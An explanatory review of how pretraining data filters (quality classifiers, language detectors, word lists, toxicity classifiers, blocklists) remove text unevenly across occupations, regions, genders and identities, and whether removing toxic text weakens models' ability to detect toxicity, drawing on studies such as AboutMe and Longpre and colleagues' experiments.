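A filter can remove text that a group writes (a Nigerian engineer's blog about bridges), text that mentions the group (a foreign journalist's report about Nigerians), or both. Document-level filters remove both kinds of text unevenly. Quality classifiers choose largely by subject, so home inspectors lose far more of their pages than journalists do, and language detectors remove English pages from Asia more often than those from other regions. The C4 word list removes mentions of women more often than mentions of men, while quality classifiers remove mentions of men more often. There seems to be no published audit of who loses text to URL blocklists.

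### Finding out who wrote a page

Most web pages don't describe their authors, but many websites have an "about" page. For *AboutMe*, researchers gathered 10.3 million such sites from Common Crawl snapshots dated 2020 to 2023. They used software to identify each site's topic, its country, and whether it belonged to a person or an organization, all from the "about" page. For individuals, the software also picked out the roles they gave themselves, such as "teacher", "quilter" or "mom". The software found a country for 63% of the sites, and a manual check suggested that about 91% of those labels were right. The researchers left out race and gender, which people state less often and software can easily get wrong.

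They then took one other page at random from each site and ran ten document-level filters on it. The filters were four quality classifiers, four language detectors, a score for how closely a page's wording resembles Wikipedia's, and the heuristic rules DeepMind used for its Gopher model.

Because developers choose different thresholds, the researchers looked at two extremes for most filters. One keeps only the 10% of pages with the highest scores, and the other removes only the 10% with the lowest. A classifier whose scores didn't differ between groups would keep 10% of each group's pages in the first case and remove 10% in the second.

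### Quality classifiers as topic filters

The four quality classifiers use the same method and the same examples of "bad" text, so the differences between the rows below come from the examples of "good" text each developer chose.

| Good examples | Topic kept most | Topic removed most | Role kept most | Role removed most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | News, 27% | Homes, 21% | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |
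| Reddit-linked pages | News, 32% | Real estate, 20% | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News, 28% | Blogs, 21% | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
| Wikipedia | Research, 26% | Cleaning and repair, 22% | Laureate, 35% | Wedding planner, 21% |

The first row shows the reconstruction of GPT-3's filter that gave higher scores to school newspapers from wealthier ZIP codes. When Reddit-linked pages are the only good examples, game developers' pages do best, roughly as one would expect from Reddit's users. When Wikipedia pages are the only good examples, the classifier favors pages by composers and sopranos and removes a fifth of the pages by people who call themselves "momma".

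These preferences depend more on subject than on how well people write. When people in a favored role used more of their profession's vocabulary, their pages tended to score even higher. For the least favored roles, such as home inspector, using more of that vocabulary made no difference or lowered the score.

The researchers also used regressions to separate the effects of topic, length, region and type of author. For the GPT-3 reconstruction, the highest- and lowest-scoring topics differed by almost one standard deviation, while the largest gap between continents was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. American pages scored slightly lower than African ones when topic and length were held constant. All these characteristics together explained only 12% of the variation in scores.

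Pages by people in more prestigious occupations scored slightly higher on all five model-based quality filters, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.23. The GPT-3 reconstruction put 15% of individuals' pages in its top tenth but only 8% of organizations' pages, partly because many organizations' sites are shops. The researchers had expected organizations to do better than individuals, since they can pay editors.

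The Gopher rules also removed many pages from shops. They removed 47% of pages from fashion sites, compared with 19% from legal sites. The most common reason was that a page had fewer than the required 50 words. Jewelry designers lost 42% of their pages and illustrators 38%. Their work is visual, and a page of photographs with a price list contains very little text. A text model probably loses little from any one such page, but these people's work becomes hard to find in the data.

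### English from Asia

Language detectors meant to keep only English text remove English from some regions more often than from others. One detector, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Every page in the test had already scored above 0.5 on another English detector, so the comparison excludes any English text that failed that check.

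Topic explains some of the gap. About 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a cluster about manufacturing equipment, and such pages often consist of product names and specifications. But Asian pages still had the lowest scores on all four detectors in regressions that controlled for topic. They scored 0.07 to 0.17 standard deviations below African pages, the baseline.

*AboutMe* gives two other reasons. Detectors can mistake English for another language when it contains many names of products, people or places from outside the English-speaking world. Other pages are in fact multilingual, such as a company's site with each paragraph in both Chinese and English. Detectors usually give the whole page one score, so the Chinese text can get the English text removed too. A developer could avoid this by checking each paragraph separately and keeping the English ones. The study doesn't report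 how much of the loss each reason causes, and only the first is clearly a mistake.

How many pages are lost also depends on the threshold. The researchers removed pages that CLD2 scored below 0.99, while the Pile's developers used a threshold of 0.50, which would remove fewer. For fastText, the researchers tested a threshold of 0.68, close to the 0.65 used for RefinedWeb.

Even without these filters, the data would represent the world's English very unevenly. The software linked 3.0 million sites to the United States, nearly half of the sites it could place, and only 335,000 to India. As with African American Language, the scarcity begins with what is on the web and what the crawler collects.

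### Newer classifiers have different favorites

*AboutMe* predates the filters behind FineWeb-Edu and *DataComp-LM*, and nobody seems to have repeated its analysis of occupations with them. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) examined which subjects these filters favor by sorting web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and comment sections. Both filters increased the share of politics, health, science and history. The *DataComp-LM* filter kept much more about entertainment and games than the FineWeb-Edu filter did, and many more comment sections and pieces of creative writing.

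To find out how much of each filter's benefit came from changing the subject mix, they copied the mix without the filter. They gave each topic and format the share it had after filtering, but picked the pages within it at random. Models with a billion parameters then took nine standard tests:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before quality filtering | 51.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter | 54.2 |
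| Its mix of topics and formats only | 53.8 |
| *DataComp-LM*'s filter | 55.1 |
| Its mix of topics and formats only | 52.8 |

The mix of subjects and kinds of page alone reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's gain but only 35% of the other filter's. FineWeb-Edu's filter seems to help on these tests mainly by changing that mix.

*The FineWeb Datasets* reports that this filter reduces the share of text about business, finance and law, about film and theater, and about travel and real estate. Real estate agents therefore probably still lose more text than most groups. Who loses text depends heavily on which filter a developer chooses. Lawyers, for example, were among the groups whose text the Gopher rules removed least, but the newer filter reduces the share of text about law.

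Losing these subjects can also make a model worse at some tasks. Wettig and colleagues looked for the mix of topics that most improved scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. The best mix had more pages about home, hobbies, fashion and beauty, which the older filters tended to discard. FineWeb-Edu's filter lowered the HellaSwag score by 1.5 points compared with unfiltered text.

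One remedy is to compare pages only with others on the same topic. Wettig and colleagues set the topic mix first, then used the quality classifier to choose pages within each topic and format. This raised FineWeb-Edu's average test score from 54.2 to 56.2. Ettinger and colleagues filtered Olmo 3's data for quality within each topic, so a page about plumbing didn't have to outscore one about physics. This keeps the classifier from removing a whole topic, but it can still favor some occupations within that topic. Developers must still decide how much of each topic to use, usually by looking at test scores.

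Quality filters may also affect queer slang. *SLAyiNG* (2025) took sentences containing such slang and compared their scores from Dolma's filters with how well a model trained on Dolma predicted them. The model's performance correlated with the quality scores but not the toxicity scores, which suggests that quality filters are the more likely cause of any loss. But this is only a correlation across terms, and some sentences may be easier to predict regardless of filtering.

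### What developers report

To study mentions of people, Stranisci and Hardmeier first had to find out which harm filters developers used. They collected 55 documents, made up of technical reports on models that ranked high on six public leaderboards and papers that those reports cited for their filtering. The documents cover models from BERT to those of 2024. For ten of the models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no description of a filter for harmful content. Other reports have only a sentence or two on their filters. The one for Google's Gemma mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without naming them.

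Older reports often don't discuss harm because their developers trained on trusted collections such as Wikipedia and books. After researchers began criticizing what models learned from the web, some developers published their filters and the results. Developers later disclosed less as attention moved to post-training. Among the filters in the survey, Dolma's toxicity classifier stands out because its developers checked how it treated different dialects of English.

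The survey classifies only one model, Falcon, under URL blocklists. But Meta also described removing listed domains for Llama 3, which the survey classifies under "safety policy", so the true number is higher.

### Mentions of women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven document-level filters on five samples of the August 2024 crawl, each with about 103,000 English pages. They used software to find people's names and match them to entries in Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, to get each person's gender, birthplace and occupation. They divided people into Western and "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The samples had an average of 128,025 mentions, of which 79% were of men and two-thirds were of Western men.

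The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed:

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
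| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality classifier, OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The C4 word list and two of the toxicity classifiers clearly removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The difference was negligible for Perspective. The researchers conclude that such filters systematically make women less visible. However, the effect on the overall balance is small. Based on these figures, the C4 word list would lower women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The OpenWebText quality classifier would instead raise it to 24.7%, a change about ten times as large.

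The study doesn't explain why quality classifiers remove more men. The classifiers may give low scores to some subjects in which men are mentioned more often, which would fit the results for authors.

The harm filters would remove more in practice than the table shows, because the researchers applied them to single sentences, whereas C4's filter discards the whole page. The researchers also counted only people well known enough to appear on Wikipedia, so the results may not hold for private individuals, such as a neighbor or a patient mentioned in a news story.

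Some matches had nothing to do with harm. Hatebase is a list meant to catch racism and misogyny, but the refined version in this test often matched the phrases "married to" and "of white". One of the most common matches for the C4 list was "dick", which is an insult and a word for a body part but also a man's first name, so the list may have removed some men because of their name.

### Classifiers that disagree about toxicity

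Two developers who both say they removed toxic text may have removed quite different sentences. In the same experiment, Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's fastText classifier 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of Perspective's sentences, and the fastText classifier flagged 77% of them. But profanity-check flagged only 36% of the fastText classifier's sentences, and the fastText classifier missed more than half of profanity-check's.

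Thresholds account for part of this. Stranisci and Hardmeier required a score of at least 0.8 from Perspective and profanity-check. A lower threshold would have made Perspective flag more sentences, but it wouldn't necessarily have brought the other two filters closer together, because each flagged many sentences that the other didn't flag.

Two quality classifiers were more likely to keep sentences that a harm filter had flagged than to keep other sentences. The one trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and, according to the paper's text, 93.5% of the flagged ones, though a table in the same paper gives 90.5%. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Longpre and colleagues also found that quality and toxicity scores tended to rise together.

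### Transgender people, women and Central Americans

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran a larger audit, covering gender identity and region, in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They tested four pretraining filters on sentences from the August 2024 crawl, counting named people as well as nationalities and words such as "woman". They also tested three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's prompts and answers after its release.

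| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
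| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |

The paper concludes that all the filters and guardrails flag these groups too often. Its figures support this for the guardrails, but of the four pretraining filters, only the C4 word list clearly flags them too often. HateBERT flagged almost nothing, and Hatebase flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people, apparently because its list has few slurs against transgender people.

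The percentages also don't measure how much text about each group a filter would remove from the web, because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. The C4 word list flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women in that set. In the earlier experiment, which covered all sentences that named a person, the same list removed only 3% to 4% of mentions of women.

This choice can make the word list appear to treat groups differently when it doesn't. Suppose the word list flags 40 of every 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the other filters flag another 40 about the first group and another 10 about the second. The word list's share of flagged sentences would be 50% for the first group and 80% for the second, even though it flagged both at the same rate. The results for women agree with the earlier experiment, which didn't have this problem, but the results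 for transgender people and Central Americans have no such support.

The Central American figure is so high that it probably reflects a peculiarity of the sample. The UN region includes Mexico, so the cause could be pornographic pages that use nationalities as labels, or it could be repeated text from a few sites. The paper gives no examples that would identify the cause.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove them. They would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those a guardrail had flagged. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included extra sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so plainly hateful or pornographic sentences that every system flagged were underrepresented. The percentages are therefore not error rates for the web.

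The students gave the same answer 85% of the time. They wanted to remove 41 sentences for presenting sex workers as commodities, and to keep 22 because sex workers would otherwise be missing from the data. These cases were hard because some sentences in the two groups were very similar advertisements. Other cases were easier, such as a description of how doctors examine warts, which Dolma's classifier flagged and one student wanted to keep for people who have warts.

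### Are some of these removals intended?

A developer could reply that a filter for sexual text is supposed to remove pornography, and that if pornography mentions women more often than men, the filter will remove more mentions of women. The evidence partly supports this. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked up the occupations of the people mentioned in sentences flagged by the word lists and toxicity classifiers. The most common occupation for Western women was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common before filtering. For men, the occupations hardly changed. The researchers accept that removing this material isn't necessarily bad.

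They don't report how large the gap between women and men would be without pornographic performers, though this would be easy to calculate from their data and would show how much of the gap the developer's reply explains. Some of the gap may remain, since actors, film directors and television actors were also among the occupations removed most often for Western women.

The reply works less well for sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues found that many of the pages mentioning "gay" or "lesbian" that C4's word list removed were neither sexual nor offensive. A similar skew appears in image data, even without a list of forbidden words. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined a filter that keeps an image if its caption seems to match it, and found that the filter excluded captions with LGBTQ+ terms at higher rates. Developers use this filter to get well-matched captions, so it is hard to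 call these exclusions its purpose.

Quality and language filters need a different defense. A developer may want to remove pages of product codes, and *AboutMe* reports that many of the pages its researchers read from the most heavily filtered topics were like this. It's harder to argue that anyone meant to favor game developers over home inspectors, or to discard an English page because it names people in Seoul. Some site owners don't want their writing in a training dataset, so removing it is no loss to them.

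### URL blocklists

The studies above all tested document-level filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier list URL blocklists among their eight types of filter but didn't test one. Penedo and colleagues checked the domains responsible for the most matches, which shows how many pages a wrong entry can remove but not whose pages they are. Abadji and colleagues came closest to a demographic finding when they noticed LGBTQI+ sites among the pages that UT1 had wrongly tagged as adult. They read only a hundred pages, far too few to show whether such sites are wrongly tagged more often than others.

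Filtering by source probably removes more of some groups' writing than others'. The UT1 blocklist covers pornography sites and sites with user-generated content, including several social networks. Blocking a social network removes everything people write there, so the effect on a group depends on how many of its members use that network and how many have their own website.

The *AboutMe* data would make this fairly easy to test. Anyone could look up its 10.3 million hosts in UT1 and compare the share blocked for each role, topic and country. Even if only three in a thousand matched, there would be about 30,000 sites to compare. The test would miss people who publish only on social networks, because they have no site with an "about" page.

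Crawlers also select by source when they choose which hosts to visit, and there is some evidence that this can reduce geographic variety. Common Crawl gives priority to hosts that can be reached from many others through few links. In simulations in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) with room for only 10% of the pages, this roughly halved the number of top-level domains, such as .com or .jp, compared with choosing hosts at random. That only loosely suggests less variety of countries, since country-specific endings identified the location of just 10% of the *AboutMe* sites.

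Ostendorff also found that a document-level filter can act much like a blocklist for some sites. Across ten classifiers, differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in page scores. If a few pages from a home inspector's website score badly, the rest probably will too, so the filter can remove most of the site even though nobody chose to block it.

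## Does filtering weaken a model's ability to recognize toxic language?

Removing toxic text from pretraining data makes a model somewhat worse at recognizing toxic language. In the main experiment on this question, Longpre and colleagues found that the strictest document-level filter lowered detection scores by about 5%, and removing a large source such as books lowered them by 1% to 2%. Document-level filters reduced toxic generation far more than removing sources did, for a similar loss of detection. The models were small by today's standards, and the researchers trained each one only once.

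### The same tests for both kinds of filtering

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile, some of them to study questions other than filtering, such as how quickly training data goes out of date. To test document-level filtering, they scored each document with Perspective API and removed everything above a threshold, which ranged from 0.95 (only the most toxic documents) down to 0.3. They also tried filtering with C4's word list. To test source-level filtering, they sorted the Pile's 22 sources into nine groups and left out one group at a time. All of these models took the same toxicity tests, so the two levels of filtering can be compared.

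To test detection, the researchers fine-tuned each model on three labeled datasets. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes that a statement implies, DynaHate contains hateful text that people wrote to fool a classifier, and Toxigen contains subtle hostility toward minority groups. Fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps of 128 examples each. The score is the chance that a model rates a random toxic example as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%.

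To test generation, they collected 25 continuations of each prompt from a standard set and measured how often at least one was toxic, meaning Perspective scored it 0.5 or higher. For a second set of prompts, about gender, race and religion, they measured the share of continuations that were toxic. They had also used Perspective to filter the pretraining data, so the generation results favor the Perspective filters.

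The tables below give average percentage changes from the model trained on the full dataset. A detection score of −1 means the model scored 1% lower on average, which is slightly less than one point.

### Removing toxic documents

| Documents removed | C4 left | Detection | Toxic generation | Pile left | Detection | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92.2% | +1.4 | +15.6 | | | |
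| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7 | 0.0 | 99.1% | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9 | −9.0 | 97.4% | −0.9 | −9.2 |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6 | −23.8 | 90.8% | −1.0 | −18.1 |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8 | −35.0 | 80.7% | −1.6 | −26.7 |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2 | −52.1 | 60.1% | −2.7 | −31.1 |
| Any with a listed word | 78.6% | −1.8 | −25.6 | 70.7% | −1.6 | −28.0 |

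Stricter filters reduced how much toxic text the models wrote, but also made the models worse at recognizing it. Averaged over the detection tests, the model trained on all of C4 ranked the toxic example first in 88.9% of pairs. This fell to 87.5% with a filter threshold of 0.7 and to 84.3% with the stricter threshold of 0.3. These drops amount to 13% and 41% more mistakes, respectively.

The figure for the strictest C4 filter may be too high, though. Most of the loss comes from DynaHate, where the score in one round fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The Toxigen score fell by less than one point. The same threshold removed almost the same share of the Pile, but the score in that DynaHate round fell only from 84.1 to 81.3.

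Since Longpre and colleagues trained each model once, some of these differences must be due to chance. Their results give a rough measure of how much, because unfiltered C4 appears in two tables, once as the baseline for toxicity filters and once for quality filters. The training data should be the same in both, but the scores differ. On Social Bias Frames, it scores 91.2 in one table and 93.1 in the other. On the prompts about gender, race and religion, 3.9% of continuations were toxic in one and 3.4% in the other. They don't explain whether these are two separately trained models or one model tested twice. The detection differences nearly cancel out, leaving the averages about 0.2% apart, while the generation averages are 4.5% apart.

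A single difference of one or two percent in detection is therefore weak evidence. The trend across thresholds is much stronger evidence. On both datasets, detection got worse at every step as the threshold dropped from 0.95 to 0.3. If the threshold made no difference, five models would fall into that order by chance once in 120 tries, and two sets of five would both do so once in 14,400. The trend also doesn't depend on the baseline, which could have been a lucky run that made all the filtered models look bad.

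Of the toxicity filters, the one that removed the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores produced the model that was best at detecting toxicity. The model improved on every detection test, and the average gain is about the same whichever baseline is used. However, toxic generation rose by 16%, which is surprisingly large because removing 8% of the text raises the share of everything else by only about 8%.

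Longpre and colleagues recommend such inverse filters to developers who mainly want a good detector. They argue that developers should prioritize detection during pretraining because other methods can reduce toxic generation later. Whether this is good advice depends on how well those later methods work.

### Quality filtering has the opposite effect on detection

The quality filters in the same study also worked on individual documents. They used a classifier that Google had built for its PaLM and GLaM models, with Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as the good examples. The mildest filter removed 9% of C4 and hardly changed detection. The strictest removed 54% and improved detection by 1.8%. (A caption in the paper says that quality filtering made detection worse, but the scores beneath it show the reverse.)

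The model trained with the strictest quality filter detected toxic language slightly better than the one trained with the inverse toxicity filter, with an average score of 90.3 against 90.1. This may be because training on better text improves a model at most tasks, including this one. A larger share of toxic text probably isn't the reason, since the researchers found little difference in toxicity between documents with high and low quality scores.

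Toxic generation rose by 7% to 11% with the quality filters, but it also rose by 10% when the researchers removed the highest-quality text instead. It would be odd for opposite filters to have the same effect, so it is likelier that the unfiltered model in this comparison happened to produce little toxic text. Compared with the other unfiltered C4 result, all five increases are only 3% to 6%.

Toxicity filtering also made the models worse at answering questions. The researchers taught each model the task with one set of questions, then tested it on a wide range of others:

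| Documents removed from C4 | C4 left | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| Lowest quality, mildest filter | 91% | +2.5 |
| Lowest quality, strictest filter | 46% | +0.7 |

These questions had nothing to do with toxicity. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the models may have done worse simply because they were trained on less text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the strictest quality filter removed more text than any of the toxicity filters, and the resulting model still did slightly better than the one trained on unfiltered data. They didn't train a model on a random 61% of C4, which would have shown how much of the drop came from having less text.

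Some results also differ greatly from the average. The strictest quality filter lowered scores on questions about books by 6.7%, even though the classifier's examples of good text included books.

### Removing whole sources

The next table sets source removals from the Pile beside document-level filters that removed similar shares of it.

| Text removed from the Pile | Level | Share removed | Detection | Toxic generation |
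|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Source | 2.1% | −0.4 | +4.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | Document | 2.6% | −0.9 | −9.2 |
| Books | Source | 6.9% | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| OpenWebText2 | Source | 6.9% | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | Document | 9.2% | −1.0 | −18.1 |
| Biomedical papers | Source | 14.9% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Code and mathematics | Source | 19.1% | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | Document | 19.3% | −1.6 | −26.7 |
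| Common Crawl | Source | 26.9% | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Any with a listed word | Document | 29.3% | −1.6 | −28.0 |

Removing Common Crawl and applying the word list each removed over a quarter of the Pile and lowered toxicity detection by between 1.5% and 2%. But the word list reduced toxic generation by 28%, while removing Common Crawl reduced it by only 2%. Removing books compares a little better with document filtering, but filtering at a toxicity threshold of 0.7 still reduced toxic generation about three times as much, with a slightly smaller loss of detection.

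The size of the books collection is uncertain. The paper reports it as 6.9% of the Pile but also as 118 GB, which would be about 14% of the Pile's 825 GB. The comparison has the same result with either share.

The gap most likely exists because toxic text is spread across many sources. Leaving out Common Crawl removes harmless pages along with toxic ones, and the model can still learn to write insults from novels, film subtitles and pages linked from Reddit. A document-level filter checks documents from all of these sources. Perspective's double role can't fully explain the result, since the word list did almost as well without using Perspective's scores.

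These source removals don't test a URL blocklist either, because Longpre and colleagues removed ordinary collections chosen by subject rather than toxicity, and the Pile's creators had already excluded some sources as too toxic or explicit. Blocking a hundred forums known for racist abuse might reduce toxic generation much more for the same amount of text removed. Nobody seems to have measured how that would affect toxicity detection.

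The detection results for individual sources are fairly convincing. Removing books, OpenWebText2 or Common Crawl lowered detection by at least 1.3% in each case, while removing any of the other six groups, which include court documents and academic papers, changed it by between −0.4% and +0.2%. Those three sources had the highest concentrations of text that Perspective rates as toxic. Removing Common Crawl also lowered question-answering scores by 4.8%, and removing books lowered them by 2.7%.

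The generation results are less reliable. About two-thirds of the 6.2% drop for books comes from the prompts about gender, race and religion, where the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.6% to 4.0%. Each of those figures has a margin of error of at least 0.7 points. The 4.2% rise after removing Wikipedia is no bigger than the gap between the two results for unfiltered C4. Wikipedia was only 2% of the text, so removing it should hardly have changed how much toxic language the model read, even though it contains little profanity. With Common Crawl removed, the model even gave toxic continuations to harmless prompts slightly more often. None of these numbers alone is a good enough reason to add or remove a source.

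### Does a model need toxic text, or just informal text?

Removing a source changes the style and subject of the training data as well as its toxicity. A model trained without Reddit or web pages may recognize fewer insults only because its training data contains less informal writing.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, separated these two possibilities. They used OLMo 1B, a small open model whose pretraining text had already been through Dolma's toxicity filter. Starting from the last checkpoint before pretraining finished, they repeated the final 4 billion tokens, replacing about 5% with Reddit documents that the filter would reject. For another version, they used only the harmless sentences from such documents. They trained each version three times with different selections of Reddit text.

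To measure detection, the researchers trained a linear probe on each model. The probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations for a comment to predict whether the comment is toxic. If it succeeds, the model must already represent the difference in some form. Models trained on toxic Reddit text did better on this test than the original model, while those trained only on harmless Reddit sentences did not. In this experiment, the improvement therefore came from the toxic text itself, and a document-level filter that removes that text loses the improvement even if it keeps the rest of the source.

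*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* also found more accurate probes after adding text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse.

Training on toxic text made Wang and colleagues' models write more of it, as one would expect. They then tried to keep the benefit without this drawback by changing what the model learns from each token. Normally, if a model gives the next token a probability p, its penalty is

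−log p

so training pushes p up. In one version of their method, the penalty on toxic tokens is zero. The model still reads an insult and uses it to predict the harmless words that follow, but it gets no practice at producing the insult. In the other version, the penalty on the most toxic tokens is

−log(1 − p)

which pushes p down. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 would reduce the normal penalty from 1.61 to 0.69, but would increase this one from 0.22 to 0.69.

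Both versions recognized toxic text better than the model trained on it normally, and both generated much less of it. The version with the reversed penalty became slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, probably because it learned from the classifier's mistakes to avoid some ordinary words. The version with the zero penalty did not get worse at this. A model can therefore become better at recognizing toxic text while generating less of it. Filtering by source or by document can't achieve this, because a model learns nothing from text that the developer discards.

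Experiments on older kinds of model give mixed results. *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* describes HateBERT, a version of Google's 2018 model BERT trained further on 43 million tokens from Reddit communities banned for abuse. HateBERT beat BERT on three tests of abuse detection. *Thesis Distillation* (2023) compared word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Embeddings trained on sources such as 4chan and Urban Dictionary were better for detecting hate speech than those trained on informational sources. Both experiments compare sources, so the gains could come from exposure to slang as much as to hatred.

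*Spread Love Not Hate* (2022) suggests that slang, or at least familiarity with social media, helps models recognize hate speech. It compared Hindi and Marathi models trained on the most hateful tweets available, the least hateful, or a random selection, and found that all three helped equally. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' result, and the difference could come from the language, the type of model or the test method. The Hindi and Marathi models were fine-tuned on hate speech examples, which may have taught them what the harmless tweets lacked, whereas a linear probe can't add much to what a model already represents.

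### Which groups' abuse does a model miss?

A model's average detection score can stay the same while it gets better at recognizing abuse of one group and worse at recognizing abuse of another. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, found some evidence of this when they changed the political leaning of the pretraining sources.

The researchers continued the pretraining of RoBERTa, an older model mostly used for classifying text, on left-leaning or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit. They chose the text by source, using ratings of the outlets and lists of partisan Reddit communities. They also removed any text that a hate speech classifier flagged, so the models' training data differed in the politics of its sources but not, as far as the classifier could detect, in the amount of hate speech. They then fine-tuned all of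 the models in the same way on labeled hate speech.

Overall, the four models were almost equally accurate, between 88.3% and 88.8% on one dataset. The scores by target varied more:

| Sources | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Christians | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
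| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

The models trained on left-leaning sources were better at recognizing hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues write that the right-leaning ones tended to be better at recognizing hate speech against dominant groups such as men and white people. Their table supports this for white people but only partly for men, where the model trained on right-leaning news scored best and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit scored worst by far. Most of the gaps are two points or less, and the researchers give no margins of error for individual groups.

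The models showed a similar pattern when detecting false political claims. The left-leaning models were stricter with claims from right-leaning media and more lenient with CNN and the *New York Times*, and the right-leaning models did the opposite. Combining the models' answers gave better results than any single model, 90.2% against 88.8% on the hate speech dataset above. Combining models often helps regardless of their politics, so this gain doesn't show that a mixture of viewpoints was responsible.

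A source-level filter can thus affect detection without removing anything toxic. If a developer's list of trusted news sites leans one way politically, or if opt-outs remove more outlets on one side, a moderation tool built on the model may miss slightly more abuse of certain people, and the usual average score wouldn't reveal it. Longpre and colleagues didn't break down their results by target, so their study can't show whether document-level toxicity filters also have uneven effects. The errors that toxicity classifiers make on African American Language and on mentions of identity are a reason to suspect that they do.

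### Why Meta filtered Llama 2 lightly

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of open models, defends a decision not to filter, which is unusual. Meta excluded some sites known to contain a lot of personal information, which is source-level filtering, but did no "additional filtering" of the datasets. It is unclear from this wording whether the datasets had already been through basic cleaning.

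Meta argued that less filtering would make the model more useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, avoid accidentally erasing some demographic groups, and let the chat version learn safe behavior from fewer examples. Longpre and colleagues tested the first claim, and their results support it if the effect they found in 1.5-billion-parameter models also holds for Llama 2, whose largest version had 70 billion parameters. In its own discussion of pretraining safety, Meta reports measurements of toxic generation, truthfulness and bias, but no test of hate speech detection.

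Meta estimated that about 0.2% of the English documents in the training data were toxic. The estimate is probably too low because the classifier scored each line of a document and averaged the scores, so a long page with one toxic paragraph would usually count as clean.

Meta's base models didn't generate less toxic text than other models, and Meta speculated that this was because it had not filtered the pretraining data aggressively. On one test, 24.6% of the largest model's outputs were toxic, compared with 21.8% for the largest model of the previous generation, but the smallest model improved over its predecessor. Meta advised anyone using the base models to add safety measures before deployment.

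Meta dropped this policy a year later with Llama 3, removing domains that it ranked as harmful and pages with too many "dirty words". It evidently thought that toxicity detection wasn't important enough, or that filtering wouldn't weaken it enough, to justify keeping such text.

### Does the effect persist in larger models?

No one appears to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that trained large models with and without toxic text and then tested their ability to detect it by prompting, which is how most people now use such models. Stranisci and Hardmeier, reviewing earlier work on harm filters, still cite Longpre and colleagues for the finding that filtering weakens detection. Longpre and colleagues write that they can't establish whether their results carry over to prompted models, though they suspect that results from prompted models would be strongly related to theirs.

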